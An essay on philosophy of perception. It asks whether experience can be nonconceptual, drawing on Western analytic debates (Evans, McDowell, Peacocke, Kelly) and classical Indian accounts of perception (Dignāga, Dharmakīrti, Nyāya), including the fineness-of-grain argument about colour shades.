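# Non-conceptual experience, and whether perception can change a mind without concepts

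## What concepts are, and what experience without them would be

Non-conceptual experience presents the world to a creature in ways that do not depend on the creature's concepts. Philosophers of perception have argued since the 1980s over whether there is any. Suppose that an adult, a baby and a dog are in a park, looking at the same tree. The adult can think that it is a tree, that it is probably an oak, and that oaks drop their leaves in autumn. The baby and the dog presumably have no such thoughts. But each sees something solid and upright a little way off, and in some respects the tree may look the same to all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), Christopher Peacocke, one of the main defenders of nonconceptual content, now considers this continuity between human and animal perception the most important reason for believing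 in it. Others think the likeness is misleading because an adult's concepts are part of the seeing itself.

Seeing the tree may also remind the dog of a squirrel that ran up a similar trunk, and make it pull at the lead. The dog may first have to classify what it sees as a tree, or the likeness between the two trunks may be enough. Whether perception needs concepts to have such effects is a separate question from whether perception is itself made up of concepts, and the two may have different answers.

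### Content and accuracy

An experience *represents* the world if it presents things as being a certain way, which they may or may not be. Its *content* is the way it presents them as being, and its *accuracy conditions* are what the world would have to be like for that content to be correct. The adult in the park has an experience of a solid trunk about ten metres away. If there is a painted board there instead, the experience is inaccurate, even if the adult knows about the board and believes nothing false. Beliefs have content in the same sense. These definitions don't mention concepts, so anyone who thinks the content of experience requires concepts has to argue for it.

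Some sensory states may have no content at all. In *A New Framework for Conceptualism*, Bengson, Grube and Korman (2011) give the example of closing one's eyes and seeing only black. One seems to see black without seeming to see a thing that is black. They call this relation to a property "sensory awareness" and reserve "perceptual experience" for states that can be accurate or inaccurate. They hold that all perceptual experience is conceptual but allow that sensory awareness is not. So even a conceptualist can accept that some conscious states don't involve concepts, and the dispute is over states that can be accurate or inaccurate.

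### What it takes to have a concept

A concept is a constituent of thoughts that a thinker can use again in reasoning. The concept *tree* appears in both the thought that this tree is old and the thought that trees need water, so a thinker who has both thoughts can conclude that this old thing needs water. Theorists agree on little else about concepts. In *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, Byrne remarks that the different uses of the word give them endless chances to talk past one another. The concept *dog* can mean a symbol in a mental language, a body of information about dogs, an ability to identify dogs, or the meaning of the word "dog".

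Whether babies and dogs have concepts depends on how much a creature must be able to do to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three standards. On the most lenient, a creature has the concept of an F if it can tell Fs from things that are not F. A dog that reliably treats trees differently from lamp posts then has the concept *tree*, as does a baby who can sort the two by looking. A richer standard requires the creature to appreciate what would count for or against judging something to be an F. For example, it would have to appreciate that bark and roots are evidence that something is a tree, and that a line of glue up the trunk is evidence that it is not. A dog or a young baby probably fails this standard. The most demanding standard requires the creature to justify and defend the judgement. John McDowell, the best-known conceptualist, ties concepts to giving reasons,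 and if giving reasons takes language, then neither babies nor dogs have any concepts. One can resist this conclusion, because a creature's judgements might be justified even if it could not justify them, and it might identify what supports a judgement without telling anybody.

Whether the dog's experience of the tree counts as conceptual thus depends on how strict the standard for having a concept is. Some of the disagreement about animals is merely verbal in this way.

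Byrne uses a lenient standard for having concepts and concludes that "it's concepts all the way down", even in bees. Following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, he holds that having the concept *dog* is being able to think about dogs as such, and he assumes that anyone who can do this has at least one belief about dogs. He concludes that any creature with beliefs has concepts. He then argues that perceiving involves believing. Many animals never resist the information from their senses, so perception and acceptance did not need to evolve as separate steps, and the simplest hypothesis is that belief is a component of these animals' perception. Humans probably inherited the same arrangement. One objection is that people still see the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal when they know them to be equal. Byrne answers that they may hold both beliefs and keep the false one from guiding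 what they do. On his view, bees have beliefs, and therefore concepts, because they perceive.

Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, objects to the thin sense of "concept" in Byrne's earlier work on perception. If having the concept *horse* is just being able to have beliefs about horses, then beliefs are conceptual by definition, and the claim that perceptions are too is no longer very interesting. The philosophers who began the debate took a concept to be an ability that partly *explains* why someone can have those beliefs, and asked whether seeing a ripe tomato draws on the same ability as thinking that tomatoes are red. Speaks (2009), in *Nonconceptual content*, warns against the opposite mistake. He finds the notion of possessing a concept "extremely unclear" and thinks that arguments for nonconceptual content often succeed only by setting the bar implausibly high. Both warnings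 seem right. An argument that experience lacks concepts has to use a standard that ordinary thinking can meet, and an argument that experience has them should use one that some creature could conceivably fail.

### The conceptual constraint

A report of what someone believes has to reflect how that person thinks. Suppose a man believes that his car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but that would misreport the belief, because the man does not think of his car that way. The *conceptual constraint* is the general rule that the content of what people say or think must be stated using only concepts they possess.

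According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two thoughts make it appealing to specify the content of a person's mental states using only concepts that person has. The first is that a description of content should be faithful to how the person apprehends the world, and the second is that how a person apprehends the world depends on his or her concepts. Someone who accepts both will apply this constraint to perception as well as to belief. Nonconceptualists accept the first thought but reject the second. They argue that being faithful to how a tree looks to a baby requires describing it with words like "upright" and "solid", whether or not the baby has those concepts. On their view, perception can have *nonconceptual content*, which is content that a state can have even if its subject lacks the concepts needed to specify it.

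Gareth Evans brought the notion of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), partly because people can tell apart many more shades than they have colour concepts for. He held that the senses supply nonconceptual information and that judgement applies concepts to it. Kelly notes in *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* that this left Evans with the problem of how anyone gets from such an experience of an object to a thought about it. Evans also seems to have thought that perceptual information is unconscious until a thinking, concept-applying system takes it up. On this view, a creature with no concepts would take in information about a tree without consciously seeing it. Most later nonconceptualists don't share this view, and the nonconceptual experience they describe is conscious.

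Peacocke changed his mind about whether a creature with no concepts at all could have nonconceptual content. In 1992 he argued that representing a spatial world requires keeping track of places and of one's own changing position among them, and that this takes at least a rudimentary concept of oneself. José Luis Bermúdez replied that a creature can register its own position nonconceptually, as part of how the surroundings look from where it is. By 2002 Peacocke agreed. If they are right, it is possible for the dog to see where the tree is without having any concepts.

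### The generality constraint

Evans also proposed a test for conceptual thought. Anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". In an example from Toribio's *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, someone who can think that Mary is tall, and who knows what it is to be intelligent, must be able to think that Mary is intelligent. Evans explained that each thought draws on two separable abilities, one for thinking of the object and the other for thinking of something as having the property, so a thinker can use each ability in other thoughts. He took this to be a necessary truth about thinking, while Fodor took it to be a contingent fact about the thinkers that exist.

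Heck separates a weak reading of the Generality Constraint from a strong one. The weak reading says only that a creature that can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. The strong reading adds that it can do so *because* it has separate abilities to think of each object and each property. A creature could conceivably satisfy only the weak reading, but it would then be a mystery why, on becoming able to think that a is G, it could at once think the same of everything else it can think about. Only the strong reading gives a reason to say that thoughts are made up of concepts. The constraint is a stricter test for concepts than the ability to tell Fs from other things, though not because it requires a creature to give reasons. A dog might reliably tell trees from lamp posts and still be unable to combine *tree* with anything outside the few situations in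 which trees matter to it.

### The state view and the content view

"Perception is nonconceptual" can mean two things, which Heck named in 2000. On the *state view*, a creature can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts that would specify its content. On the *content view*, perception has a different kind of content from belief. The state view does not, on the face of it, imply that the contents differ in kind. A baby's perception might have exactly the same content as an adult's belief, even if the baby lacks the concepts the adult needs to hold that belief.

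On the state view, as *The Psychofunctionalist Argument Against Nonconceptualism* defines it, a type of mental state is conceptual if any subject in it must possess concepts sufficient for grasping its content, and nonconceptual if there is no such requirement. So the fact that the adult in the park has the concept *tree* doesn't show that the adult's experience is conceptual. That depends on whether the adult could have had the same experience without the concept.

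Confusing the two views can spoil an argument, and Speaks thinks this happens in Peacocke's reasoning about animals. Peacocke reasons that animals have no concepts, so the contents of their perceptions are nonconceptual. Humans share those contents, so some human perceptual content is nonconceptual too. If "nonconceptual" means "of a different kind from the content of belief", the first step fails, because a dog's lack of concepts doesn't show what kind of content its perceptions have. If it means "not grasped by the subject", the last step fails, because the adult's and the dog's perceptions might have the same content even though only the adult has to grasp it. The similarity in the park therefore does not settle the matter by itself.

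Byrne and Speaks have both argued that the usual arguments for nonconceptualism support at most the state view. For example, if an experience is too detailed for a thousand words, that shows it has a lot of content, not that the content is of a different kind. They also note that people commonly believe just what they see, and take this as a reason to give perception and belief the same sort of content. Robert Stalnaker reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He takes the content of any state to be a set of possible worlds, roughly all the ways things could be on which the state is correct. Since few believers have heard of possible worlds, on this view all content is nonconceptual, and any contrast between perceiving and believing must lie in the states.

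Heck, by contrast, defends the content view, and uses *cognitive maps*, the mental maps people and animals use to find their way, to explain what a different kind of content could be. A map of Boston and a long list of sentences about Boston might agree on every spatial fact. But maps, unlike sentences, have no negations. If a traveller finds a café where the map showed a bank, moving one marker changes the café's relation to everything near it at once, whereas a list would need many separate corrections. Heck thinks that visual experience resembles the map in this respect. This suggestion makes the content view more definite than it had often been.

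Bermúdez argued in 2007 that the state view cannot stand alone, and de Sá Pereira (2015), in *Relativizing the Opposition between Content and State Nonconceptualism*, finds three reasons in Bermúdez's paper. First, content has to capture how things appear to the subject. If the content of a baby's experience of a tree were made up of concepts the baby lacks, it would be mysterious how that content could capture how the tree looks to the baby. Second, an ability to pick out trees by sight has to come before the concept *tree* if it is to help explain how children acquire the concept, and Bermúdez doubts that a content shared with belief could describe such an ability. Third, something ought to explain why believing requires concepts and perceiving does not, and a difference in content would explain it. Replying that beliefs and perceptions have different roles in the mind only restates the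 difference, because dependence on concepts is part of what distinguishes those roles.

Toribio went further in 2008 and argued that the state view entails the content view. A statement of content must be faithful to how the creature grasps the world, which depends on its abilities, so nobody can properly ascribe conceptual content to a creature without concepts. Defenders of the state view can respond by choosing a kind of content that contains no concepts for anyone, such as a set of possible worlds, or the tree together with its colour. Toribio thinks such contents are too coarse to explain behaviour. In *Romeo and Juliet*, Tybalt can believe that Romeo loves Juliet and disbelieve that Montague's son does, although Romeo is Montague's son. Both cases involve the same man and the same relation, so a content made up only of these cannot show why Tybalt is not irrational.

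Laura Duhau replies that the difference need not lie in the content. Tybalt has two mental representations of one man, much as he might have two names for him, and both can have the same content. De Sá Pereira objects that people are conscious of the difference between the two ways of thinking of Romeo, but have no conscious access to the form of their mental symbols. He does not side with Toribio either. When a parent points at a tree and the baby looks, they attend to one thing from two angles, and describing what they share requires the coarse content that Toribio rejects. De Sá Pereira thinks propositions are tools for classifying mental states, as pounds are for classifying weights, and that different kinds of proposition suit different purposes.

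Toribio's entailment holds if content must capture how a subject grasps the world, but not everyone uses "content" that way. Whether or not the entailment holds, we can still ask if the baby needs concepts to see the tree as it does. *Nonconceptualism and content independence* counts it as a merit of the state view that one can ask this question without any notion of perceptual content.

### How much of perception needs concepts

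Conceptualists also disagree about how much of perception requires concepts. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* defines *total conceptualism* as the view that perceiving any property requires having and using a concept of that property. *Total nonconceptualism* holds that perceiving a property never requires this. *Weak conceptualism*, which lies between them, holds that perceiving something as belonging to a category requires a concept, but perceiving its exact shade or shape need not. A weak conceptualist can accept that the baby and the dog see this particular trunk, with its bend and texture, but deny that they see it *as a tree* unless they have the concept of a tree.

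Weak conceptualism depends on what it is to perceive a category. The word "green" stands for greenness without specifying a shade, but whatever in a photograph of a lawn shows that the grass is green also shows its exact shade. If all perception works like the photograph, categories come in only afterwards, with judgement, and weak conceptualism has nothing in perception to apply to.

Having a concept and using it are different conditions. An adult who has the concept *tree* may glance across the park without using it. *Yes, We Can* treats use as decisive, so that an experience has conceptual content only if the subject must use the relevant concepts in order to have it.

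### What an experience contains and what it causes

Whether an experience contains concepts is a separate question from whether its effects depend on them, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other. An adult's experience of an oak may contain no concepts and still cause the judgement that the tree is an oak, which certainly requires them. An experience full of concepts might also bring back a memory without those concepts playing any part.

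*The Psychofunctionalist Argument Against Nonconceptualism* argues that experience requires concepts. It starts from the theory that a mental state's typical causes and effects make it the state it is. It adds the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner's hypothesis that an unconscious visual system guides the fine movements of reaching and grasping, while conscious vision chiefly produces judgements and beliefs. If producing the judgement that there is a red triangle is part of what makes something an experience of a red triangle, then a creature that cannot make the judgement cannot have the experience. The paper illustrates how a state can inherit the requirements of its effects with a toy theory in which pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes upset stomachs, so that nobody without a stomach could be in pain. It concedes that this result may be implausible.

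The argument works only if conscious vision causes little besides judgements. But seeing one trunk might remind the dog of another, or make it expect a squirrel, without the dog judging that anything is a tree. If so, conscious vision may have a typical role that it could also play in a creature without concepts.

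## Seeing blue and seeing that it is blue in classical Indian philosophy

Indian philosophers argued about concepts in perception more than a thousand years before Evans. Many thought that memory plays a part in the step from seeing a thing to judging what it is, because seeing the thing reminds us of its name. They disagreed about whether any awareness comes before the name and whether the judgement that follows is still perception.

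Buddhist authors often began from a formula in the *Collection on Consciousness*, a treatise of the Abhidharma, the scholastic tradition that organized the Buddha's teaching. According to the formula, visual awareness grasps blue but not "this is blue". Mental awareness can also grasp blue, and it can grasp "this is blue" once it has grasped the name. Thompson (2023), in *What's in a Concept?*, says the treatise probably dates from the first century CE, while Chaturvedi (2018), in *Concepts, Attention, and the Contents of Conscious Visual Experience*, puts it in the second century BCE.

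The Abhidharma philosophers held that the world consists of momentary qualities, such as a speck of blue that exists for an instant, and that a blue pot is only a bundle of these. By the time mental awareness arises, the speck that the eye registered has gone. A name can last from one moment to the next, so it gives the mind something constant to think about.

### Dignāga and Dharmakīrti

Dignāga (c. 480–540), who founded the Buddhist tradition of logic and epistemology, defined perception as awareness free of conceptual construction. By conceptual construction he meant connecting a thing with a name, a genus and so on, and he listed five kinds of word for doing this: proper names, genus words like "cow", quality words like "white", action words and substance words. He thought that only unique particulars are real and that the mind makes up the general features these words seem to stand for.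 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Concepts in Classical Indian Philosophy* gives the example of someone encountering garlic for the first time, who can smell it but cannot smell it *as garlic*.

Dignāga cited the formula about blue to support his view. Candrakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist of a different school, objected that it was never meant as a definition of perception. He took it to mean that sensory awareness alone is insentient, and that a full cognition also needs other mental factors, including recognition. Chaturvedi sides with Candrakīrti.

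Dharmakīrti, who wrote in the sixth or seventh century, gave Dignāga's definition its most detailed defence. Chaturvedi's *Taking Non-Conceptualism Back to Dharmakīrti* reconstructs his arguments, including one about wandering attention. A person lost in thought about tomorrow still sees what is in front of them. Dharmakīrti held that two conceptual thoughts never occur at once, so the seeing cannot be a conceptual thought. Chaturvedi points out that this leaves open whether the person could classify the thing on attending to it. The argument also assumes that concepts could enter perception only as separate thoughts, which a conceptualist who takes them to be part of the seeing would deny.

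Dharmakīrti also argued that a fully vivid awareness must be nonconceptual, because any association with words dulls an appearance. He applied this even to hallucinations, holding that if a grieving man sees his dead lover as though she stood before him, his awareness is false but nonconceptual.

Dharmakīrti's argument about memory bears most directly on the step from seeing to naming. If seeing a cow required first recalling the word "cow", the memory would come between the cow and the seeing of it. But he believed that everything lasts only a moment and produces its effect in the next moment or not at all, so a cow that had not already caused the seeing could not cause it after the memory. And if the memory caused the seeing instead, people could see things that were no longer there.

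Another of his arguments does not assume that objects are momentary. People can stop thinking about a cow at will, but they cannot stop seeing one that is in plain view, and someone who imagines a horse while facing a cow still sees the cow. This shows that seeing is involuntary, but not that it is free of concepts, because some classification is involuntary too. For example, a literate adult who looks at a familiar printed word can hardly help reading it.

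Some of Dignāga's followers argued that perception is nonconceptual because it comes from the senses alone, like the awareness of infants, who do not know what words mean. Dharmakīrti objected that infants with only this kind of awareness could never learn a word, since nobody can grasp that people call this thing "red" just by sensing red things. He therefore defined conceptual construction as awareness whose content is *fit* to go with words, whether or not the creature has any words. His eighth-century commentator Dharmottara gave the example of a newborn who stops crying and takes the nipple, reasoning that the baby must recognise the nipple as the same kind of thing that fed it in a past life. The same point can be made about a baby's second feed, without assuming a past life.

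Dharmakīrti thought that perception is nonconceptual and also that babies have concepts. In Heck's terms, he held the content view, and he did not need the premise that some perceivers lack concepts. This makes it harder to dismiss his position as a quarrel about how much it takes to have a concept.

### Two stages of perception

The Nyāya and Mīmāṃsā schools were realists who opposed the Buddhists on most of this. They agreed that there is a *nirvikalpaka* perception ("without *vikalpa*"), but held that a *savikalpaka* perception ("with *vikalpa*") follows it and is equally a source of knowledge. Translators often render *vikalpa* as "concept", which can mislead because the schools disagreed about what *vikalpas* are. The Buddhists held that the mind fabricates them. Nyāya philosophers considered names conventional but took the other *vikalpas*, such as being a cow or being white, to be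 real features of things. They therefore held that in the second stage one sees an animal as qualified by a feature it really has.

Early Nyāya authors did not clearly distinguish the two stages of perception. The school's founding text defines perception as a non-verbal, unerring and well-ascertained cognition that arises from contact between sense and object. In the tenth century, Vācaspati Miśra took "non-verbal" and "well-ascertained" to name two different kinds of perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that most Nyāya philosophers took both words to describe all perception.

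Kumārila, the leading Mīmāṃsā critic of Dignāga in the seventh century, described the first stage as awareness of a pure, undifferentiated object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared it to the perception of infants and others who lack a language. The perceiver is aware only of "this" or "something", and does not pick out what the thing shares with others or what sets it apart. But Kumārila insisted that the first stage takes in both sorts of feature, because otherwise the second stage could not identify them. The comparison with infants helps us imagine the first stage, but it is not evidence that adults go through it. Dharmakīrti would also have rejected this description of infants.

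### Recalling the name

The two sides gave similar accounts of how a name comes to mind. Someone who has learned that people call a certain animal "cow" keeps a trace of that lesson. Seeing a cow later revives the trace, which brings back the name, and the person judges "this is a cow". Dharmakīrti argued that the seeing has to come first, because otherwise nothing would settle which name to recall. Vātsyāyana, who wrote the main early commentary on the Nyāya text in the fifth century, also held that perceiving a thing is the occasion for recalling its name. He added that learning the name does not change the perception, and that people use the word only when they tell others what they perceive.

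Dignāga denied that the resulting judgement is perception, because it depends on memory, and a sense organ, which is an unconscious instrument, cannot remember. Kumārila replied that memory only assists, and that the judgement is perceptual as long as the sense is still at work on the same object. He gave the example of a man who walks out of blazing sun into a dim room. The furniture is before his eyes from the start, but he takes a few moments to make it out, and when he does, he is perceiving it. If he opened his eyes for an instant, shut them and then judged "that was a table", he would be relying on memory alone and would not be perceiving. Kumārila also pointed out that the Buddhists themselves count awareness of one's own pleasure as perception, although no outer sense produces it, so they could not object in principle to the mind taking part.

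The example of the man in the dim room shows that perception can involve a delay, but not that memory can contribute to it, since the man's difficulty lies with his eyes. Kumārila's better argument is that perception includes whatever continued contact with the object supports, whereas Dignāga counted only what the object produces directly. Dignāga is right if objects last only an instant, because the object is then gone by the time its name comes to mind. If objects such as cows persist, Kumārila's criterion is more natural.

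Chaturvedi thinks that Dharmakīrti could accept that objects last and still have an objection. Milk with a little water in it looks just like milk, and only someone who already knows that milk and water are different can think that there is water in it. In the same way, the objection goes, a red patch does not display a particular, the property redness, and a tie between them. Nyāya philosophers answered that a piece of sandalwood really is brown and fragrant, so seeing it as brown is seeing it as it is. The two sides were then disagreeing about whether general features exist, which no description of what seeing is like could settle.

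### Arguments against a first stage

Bhartṛhari, a fifth-century philosopher of grammar, thought that all cognition is "shot through with language". He considered a man who brushes against grass as he walks along a path. The man's skin registers the grass, but the contact has no further effect, and Bhartṛhari did not count it as awareness. He held that to be aware of a thing, one must distinguish it from other things, and that this takes words. When opponents brought up babies, he replied that babies have a latent power of speech left over from previous births, much as a verse that one cannot quite recall is still in the mind.

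Vācaspati objected that traces from a previous life would be faint, whereas things look clear to a baby. Others pointed out that people with no musical training can hear that two notes differ without being able to name them. Defenders of Bhartṛhari cited trained listeners, who hear the notes more distinctly because they know their names. Both observations can be true if names sharpen a difference that one could already hear. The appeal to latent speech also weakens Bhartṛhari's claim, because if an awareness counts as verbal just because one could some day put it into words, the touch of the grass might count as well.

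Gaṅgeśa, the founder of the later Nyāya school, whom scholars date to either the twelfth or the fourteenth century, defended the first stage with an inference. He held that any awareness of a thing as qualified by a feature is caused in part by an earlier awareness of that feature. For example, to infer from smoke that there is fire on a mountain, one must already know what fire is. Memory usually supplies this earlier awareness, but someone who sees a cow for the first time, and sees it as a cow, has no memory of cows, and Gaṅgeśa would not appeal to memories from past lives. He concluded that the senses must first make the person aware of cowhood, neither as joined to the animal nor as separate from it.

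Gaṅgeśa also held that nobody can introspect this stage, because it is over before introspection can reach it. Besides, people tell their perceptions apart by what they see things *as*, and in this stage they do not yet see anything as anything. Even a vague awareness of "something" may already attribute a feature to its object, so the state that Kumārila described need not be the one Gaṅgeśa inferred. Gaṅgeśa's first stage looks more like the unconscious information that Evans described than like an experience. The Buddhists, unlike Gaṅgeśa, thought that people are directly aware of their own nonconceptual perceptions.

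In 2000 Arindam Chakrabarti, a philosopher who works in the Nyāya tradition, gave seven reasons for doing without the first stage. One is that if nobody can be directly aware of this stage, nobody can say what its object contributes to what a person perceives. He also thinks the stage is hard to reconcile with realism. If the world consists of things with features, an awareness that does not present the features as belonging to the things does not give access to the world as it is. He accepts that seeing a cow as a cow requires acquaintance with cowhood, but argues that the acquaintance need not come first, just as spelling "London" requires knowing the letter L but not spelling the L beforehand.

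*There is Something Wrong with Raw Perception, After All* counts the spelling analogy in Gaṅgeśa's favour, because one has to write an L to spell "London", and writing an L is not itself spelling. But one writes the L while spelling the word, so the analogy gives no reason to think that acquaintance with cowhood comes before seeing that something is a cow.

Vyāsatīrtha (1460–1539), from a rival school, attacked the causal premise. Nyāya philosophers said that to see a man holding a stick, one must first be aware of the stick. Vyāsatīrtha replied that the eye makes contact with the man and the stick together, and that one sees the man as holding the stick as long as one does not take them to be unconnected. The same could hold for a cow and its cowhood. Memory is also a counterexample, because someone who remembers a cow is aware of it as a cow, but a stored trace produces the memory without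 any new awareness of cowhood beforehand. These objections are serious because the only evidence Gaṅgeśa allowed for his first stage was an inference.

### Sharf's charge and Thompson's repair

The Abhidharma account also has a problem, because if the eye grasps blue, it must somehow tell blue from yellow before any name is available. According to Thompson, Robert Sharf argued in 2018 that Abhidharma theories cannot avoid asking how such awareness relates to conceptual cognition, but frame the question in a way that makes it insoluble. The texts admit a rudimentary *vikalpa* in sensing, which only registers what is there, and distinguish it from richer kinds that use recollection or examination. When they describe sensing as free of *vikalpa*, they mean that it lacks the richer kinds. Vasubandhu, an Abhidharma author of the fourth or fifth century, compared this to saying that a horse with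 one foot has no feet. Thompson remarks that such a horse does have a foot but cannot run, and that a theory of cognition has to explain the cognitive equivalent of running.

He begins his repair with a distinction from psychology. A person may be able to tell two blues apart side by side, yet be unable to say which is which when one appears alone. Telling them apart is discrimination, while identifying one alone requires categories. On this reading, the eye discriminates blue and the mind recognises it as blue. Thompson also cites experiments with pictures shown for as little as 13 milliseconds each, as evidence that categorising begins very early in perception. But the brain can continue processing a picture after it leaves the screen, so these experiments do not rule out an earlier stage without categories.

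The distinction makes the formula consistent but does not explain how discrimination leads to recognition. Thompson turns to Dharmakīrti's theory of exclusion, or *apoha*, to explain this. Several plants bring down a fever, each in its own way. People care about the effect, so they ignore the differences and set these plants apart from everything that does not bring down a fever. Blue things likewise form a class because people set them apart from everything that is not blue, rather than because they share a real blueness.

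In Dharmakīrti's account of seeing that something is blue, a particular meets the eye and an image arises in the next moment. The image activates a trace of an earlier experience. Influenced by the trace and by present interests and expectations, the person overlooks the differences between this image and the earlier one, takes them to be the same, and judges "this is blue". The judgment requires only an image of a kind that could go with a name, not the name itself.

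The theory may be circular. Two objects count as the same because they produce the same kind of image, and two images count as the same because they lead to the same judgement, but then something has to make the judgements the same. Dharmakīrti replied that judgements present their contents as the same, and that certain particulars by nature cause such judgements. Thompson accepts that explanations have to end somewhere and considers the theory an advance on the Abhidharma, but he does not defend Dharmakīrti's denial that things are ever really alike. That seems wise, because without any real likeness it is hard to see why a blue image should activate the trace of a blue thing and not of a yellow one.

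If resemblance does activate a memory trace, then seeing a thing revives a memory before the perceiver has classified the thing, and the classification results from this. Dharmakīrti's followers would not have extended this account to action, since they held that purposeful action always requires conceptualisation. On their view, resemblance alone does not make the newborn in Dharmottara's example take the nipple. The newborn must first judge, without words, that it is the same kind of thing as an earlier one.

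## A shade of red for which the perceiver has no word

Dharmakīrti thought that people come to judge two things blue by overlooking the differences between them. Gareth Evans's best-known argument for nonconceptual content starts from differences of this kind. Suppose that a viewer has two paint chips side by side, in very similar shades that a colour scientist might label red27 and red29. The viewer can see that the chips differ but, not being an expert, can only call each of them red. Philosophers call the argument built on such cases the argument from *fineness of grain*. It has four steps:

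1. The viewer's experience presents one chip as red27 and the other as red29, since the viewer can see that they differ.
2. The viewer has the concept *red*, but no concept of red27 or of red29.
3. If perceiving a shade required a concept of that shade, the viewer could not perceive either of them.
4. So perceiving a shade does not require a concept of it.

The same argument applies to shapes, textures and sounds. A listener without absolute pitch can tell a tone from many others by its sound without being able to name it.

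Evans put the second step as a rhetorical question, asking whether people have "as many colour concepts as there are shades" that they can discriminate. Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, reports that people can tell apart around ten million colours in standard tests, while English has eleven basic colour terms. Both figures come from 1960s research, and the eleven terms include only common single words, so "azure" and "light blue" do not count. The gap is still large in a more cautious comparison that Fred Dretske made in 1995, quoted in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*. He wrote that he could discriminate hundreds of colours but had at best a few dozen categories for them.

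But people can have more concepts than words. Someone who lacks the word "vermilion" can still think of a shade as more red than orange and more orange than blood-red. Mandik, a conceptualist, thinks that combinations like this might supply a concept for every colour people experience. To get ten million combinations out of separate scales for hue, lightness and saturation, however, a viewer would need about 215 steps on each scale, and it is doubtful that anyone could place a single colour chip that precisely by eye.

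### Thinking of a colour as "that shade"

John McDowell rejected the second step of the argument in *Mind and World* (1994). A viewer who has no word for red27 can look at the chip and think "that shade". This phrase expresses a *demonstrative concept*, whose reference depends on a sample. Since the sample supplies the shade, the concept is as fine-grained as the experience. If the viewer then judges that the chip is red, the judgement is less specific than the experience, but McDowell treats this as a move from a more determinate concept to a less determinate one rather than from one kind of content to another. He wants experience to be conceptual because he thinks it could not otherwise justify beliefs.

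The viewer has to see the shade to have this concept. Somebody who points over one shoulder at an unseen wall and says "that shade" refers to a colour without knowing what it looks like. McDowell allows, however, that a person can keep the concept after the shade is out of view. His example is a person who remembers the colour of a rose seen earlier and would like the walls of a room to be that shade. Somebody who wants the walls to be "the shade of the rose I saw on Tuesday", but has forgotten what it looked like, no longer has the shade itself in mind.

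### Recognising a shade again

McDowell requires the concept to outlast the experience, if only briefly. He thinks a thought needs some distance from whatever makes it true. He compares a concept that existed only while its sample was present to Wittgenstein's example of a man who lays his hand on top of his head and says "I know how tall I am". "That shade" therefore expresses a concept only if the viewer gains an ability to recognise the shade again.

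Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, uses this requirement to argue against McDowell. On what he calls the *re-identification condition*, people have a demonstrative concept of a shade only if they can reliably recognise it when it reappears after an interval, which may be extremely short. He imagines a viewer who sees two chips of similar green side by side and always says, correctly, that they differ. An examiner then shows the viewer one of the chips ten times, asking each time whether it is the colour that was on the left. The viewer says yes five times and no five times. This viewer can tell the shades apart but, if the condition is right, has no concept of either.

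Kelly thinks such cases are common. People choosing paint may decide that one of two chips would suit the room better, drop both, and then be unable to tell which one they preferred. They saw the difference clearly enough for it to affect their choice, but they could not recognise either shade afterwards.

Experiments on colour memory support him. Mandik cites work by Diana Raffman and by Pérez-Carpinell and colleagues, which found that people can tell certain pairs of colours apart side by side but not when one follows the other. Mandik also reconstructs an argument that Raffman based on this finding in 1995. Suppose a viewer sees red27, then a blank, then red29, and cannot say whether the colour has changed. The argument assumes that the two shades nevertheless looked different. A viewer with a concept of red27 would have remembered the shade long enough to notice the change. So this viewer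 experienced red27 without having a concept of it.

Several philosophers deny that having a concept requires this kind of memory. Philippe Chuard imagines a woman who has lost all memory of her own life but has kept her general knowledge. When she sees a triangle, she can't say whether it is the shape somebody showed her earlier, but she can say that it is a triangle, so she clearly has the concept. It is less clear that Chuard's point extends to "that shade", because she can apply *triangle* through what she knows about triangles in general, while a viewer may know nothing about red27 except how it looks.

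The example does show what is wrong with Kelly's own reason for accepting the condition. He describes a person who can tell a triangle from a square but who, when shown the triangle ten more times, only half the time identifies it as the shape that was on the left. Kelly thinks nobody would credit this person with a concept of that shape. But the person might see the triangle's shape perfectly well and have forgotten which shape was on the left.

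McDowell's reason is not compelling either. Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, agrees that some demonstrative concepts may last only as long as the experience, but sees no objection to calling them concepts. The man with his hand on his head doesn't learn how tall he is by putting it there, whereas someone who looks at a shade and thinks "that shade" knows which shade it is in the most basic way there is. Kelly himself points out that a person looking at a colour can think that it is darker than one kind of apple and lighter than a red Burgundy. So while the colour is in view, the concept seems to combine with others in reasoning, as the Generality Constraint requires. I think Kelly's objection defeats the version of conceptualism in *Mind and World*, but not a version that gives up the condition. Bill Brewer endorsed something like that condition in 1999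 and revised it in 2005.

Peacocke has a further objection to the version that requires a perceiver to be able to recognise the shade later. Even if people remembered shades as finely as they see them, a creature without this memory could have the same experiences. One could show this by asking it to match samples that were both in view. So the ability to recognise a shade later is not part of seeing it.

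Raffman's evidence still needs explaining even if the condition is dropped. Mandik accepts Chuard's example, but points out that over a few seconds people generally remember what they have conceptualised. Anyone who turns from a red page to a blue one, for example, notices the change. If viewers applied a different concept to each of Raffman's colours, they should also notice a change from one of those colours to another.

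Mandik concludes that the viewers don't apply different concepts, and suggests that the colours don't look different either when seen one after the other. Each chip on its own looks, say, light blue. The viewer applies a comparative concept only when the two lie side by side, and one then looks a darker blue than the other. In support, he notes that the same chip can look grey or bright yellow depending on what surrounds it.

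This would explain the failures of memory without nonconceptual content, but it implies that a chip seen alone looks no more specific than the concept the viewer applies to it. Mandik (2010) reports in *The Myth of Determinate Phenomenology* that Raffman had anticipated such a reply and denied that experience is only as determinate as the perceiver's concepts. Most people would probably agree with her, since a red chip on an empty table seems to look some particular red. Mandik admits that the simple form of his suggestion has weaknesses when an experiment controls for the effects of context, and he refines it.

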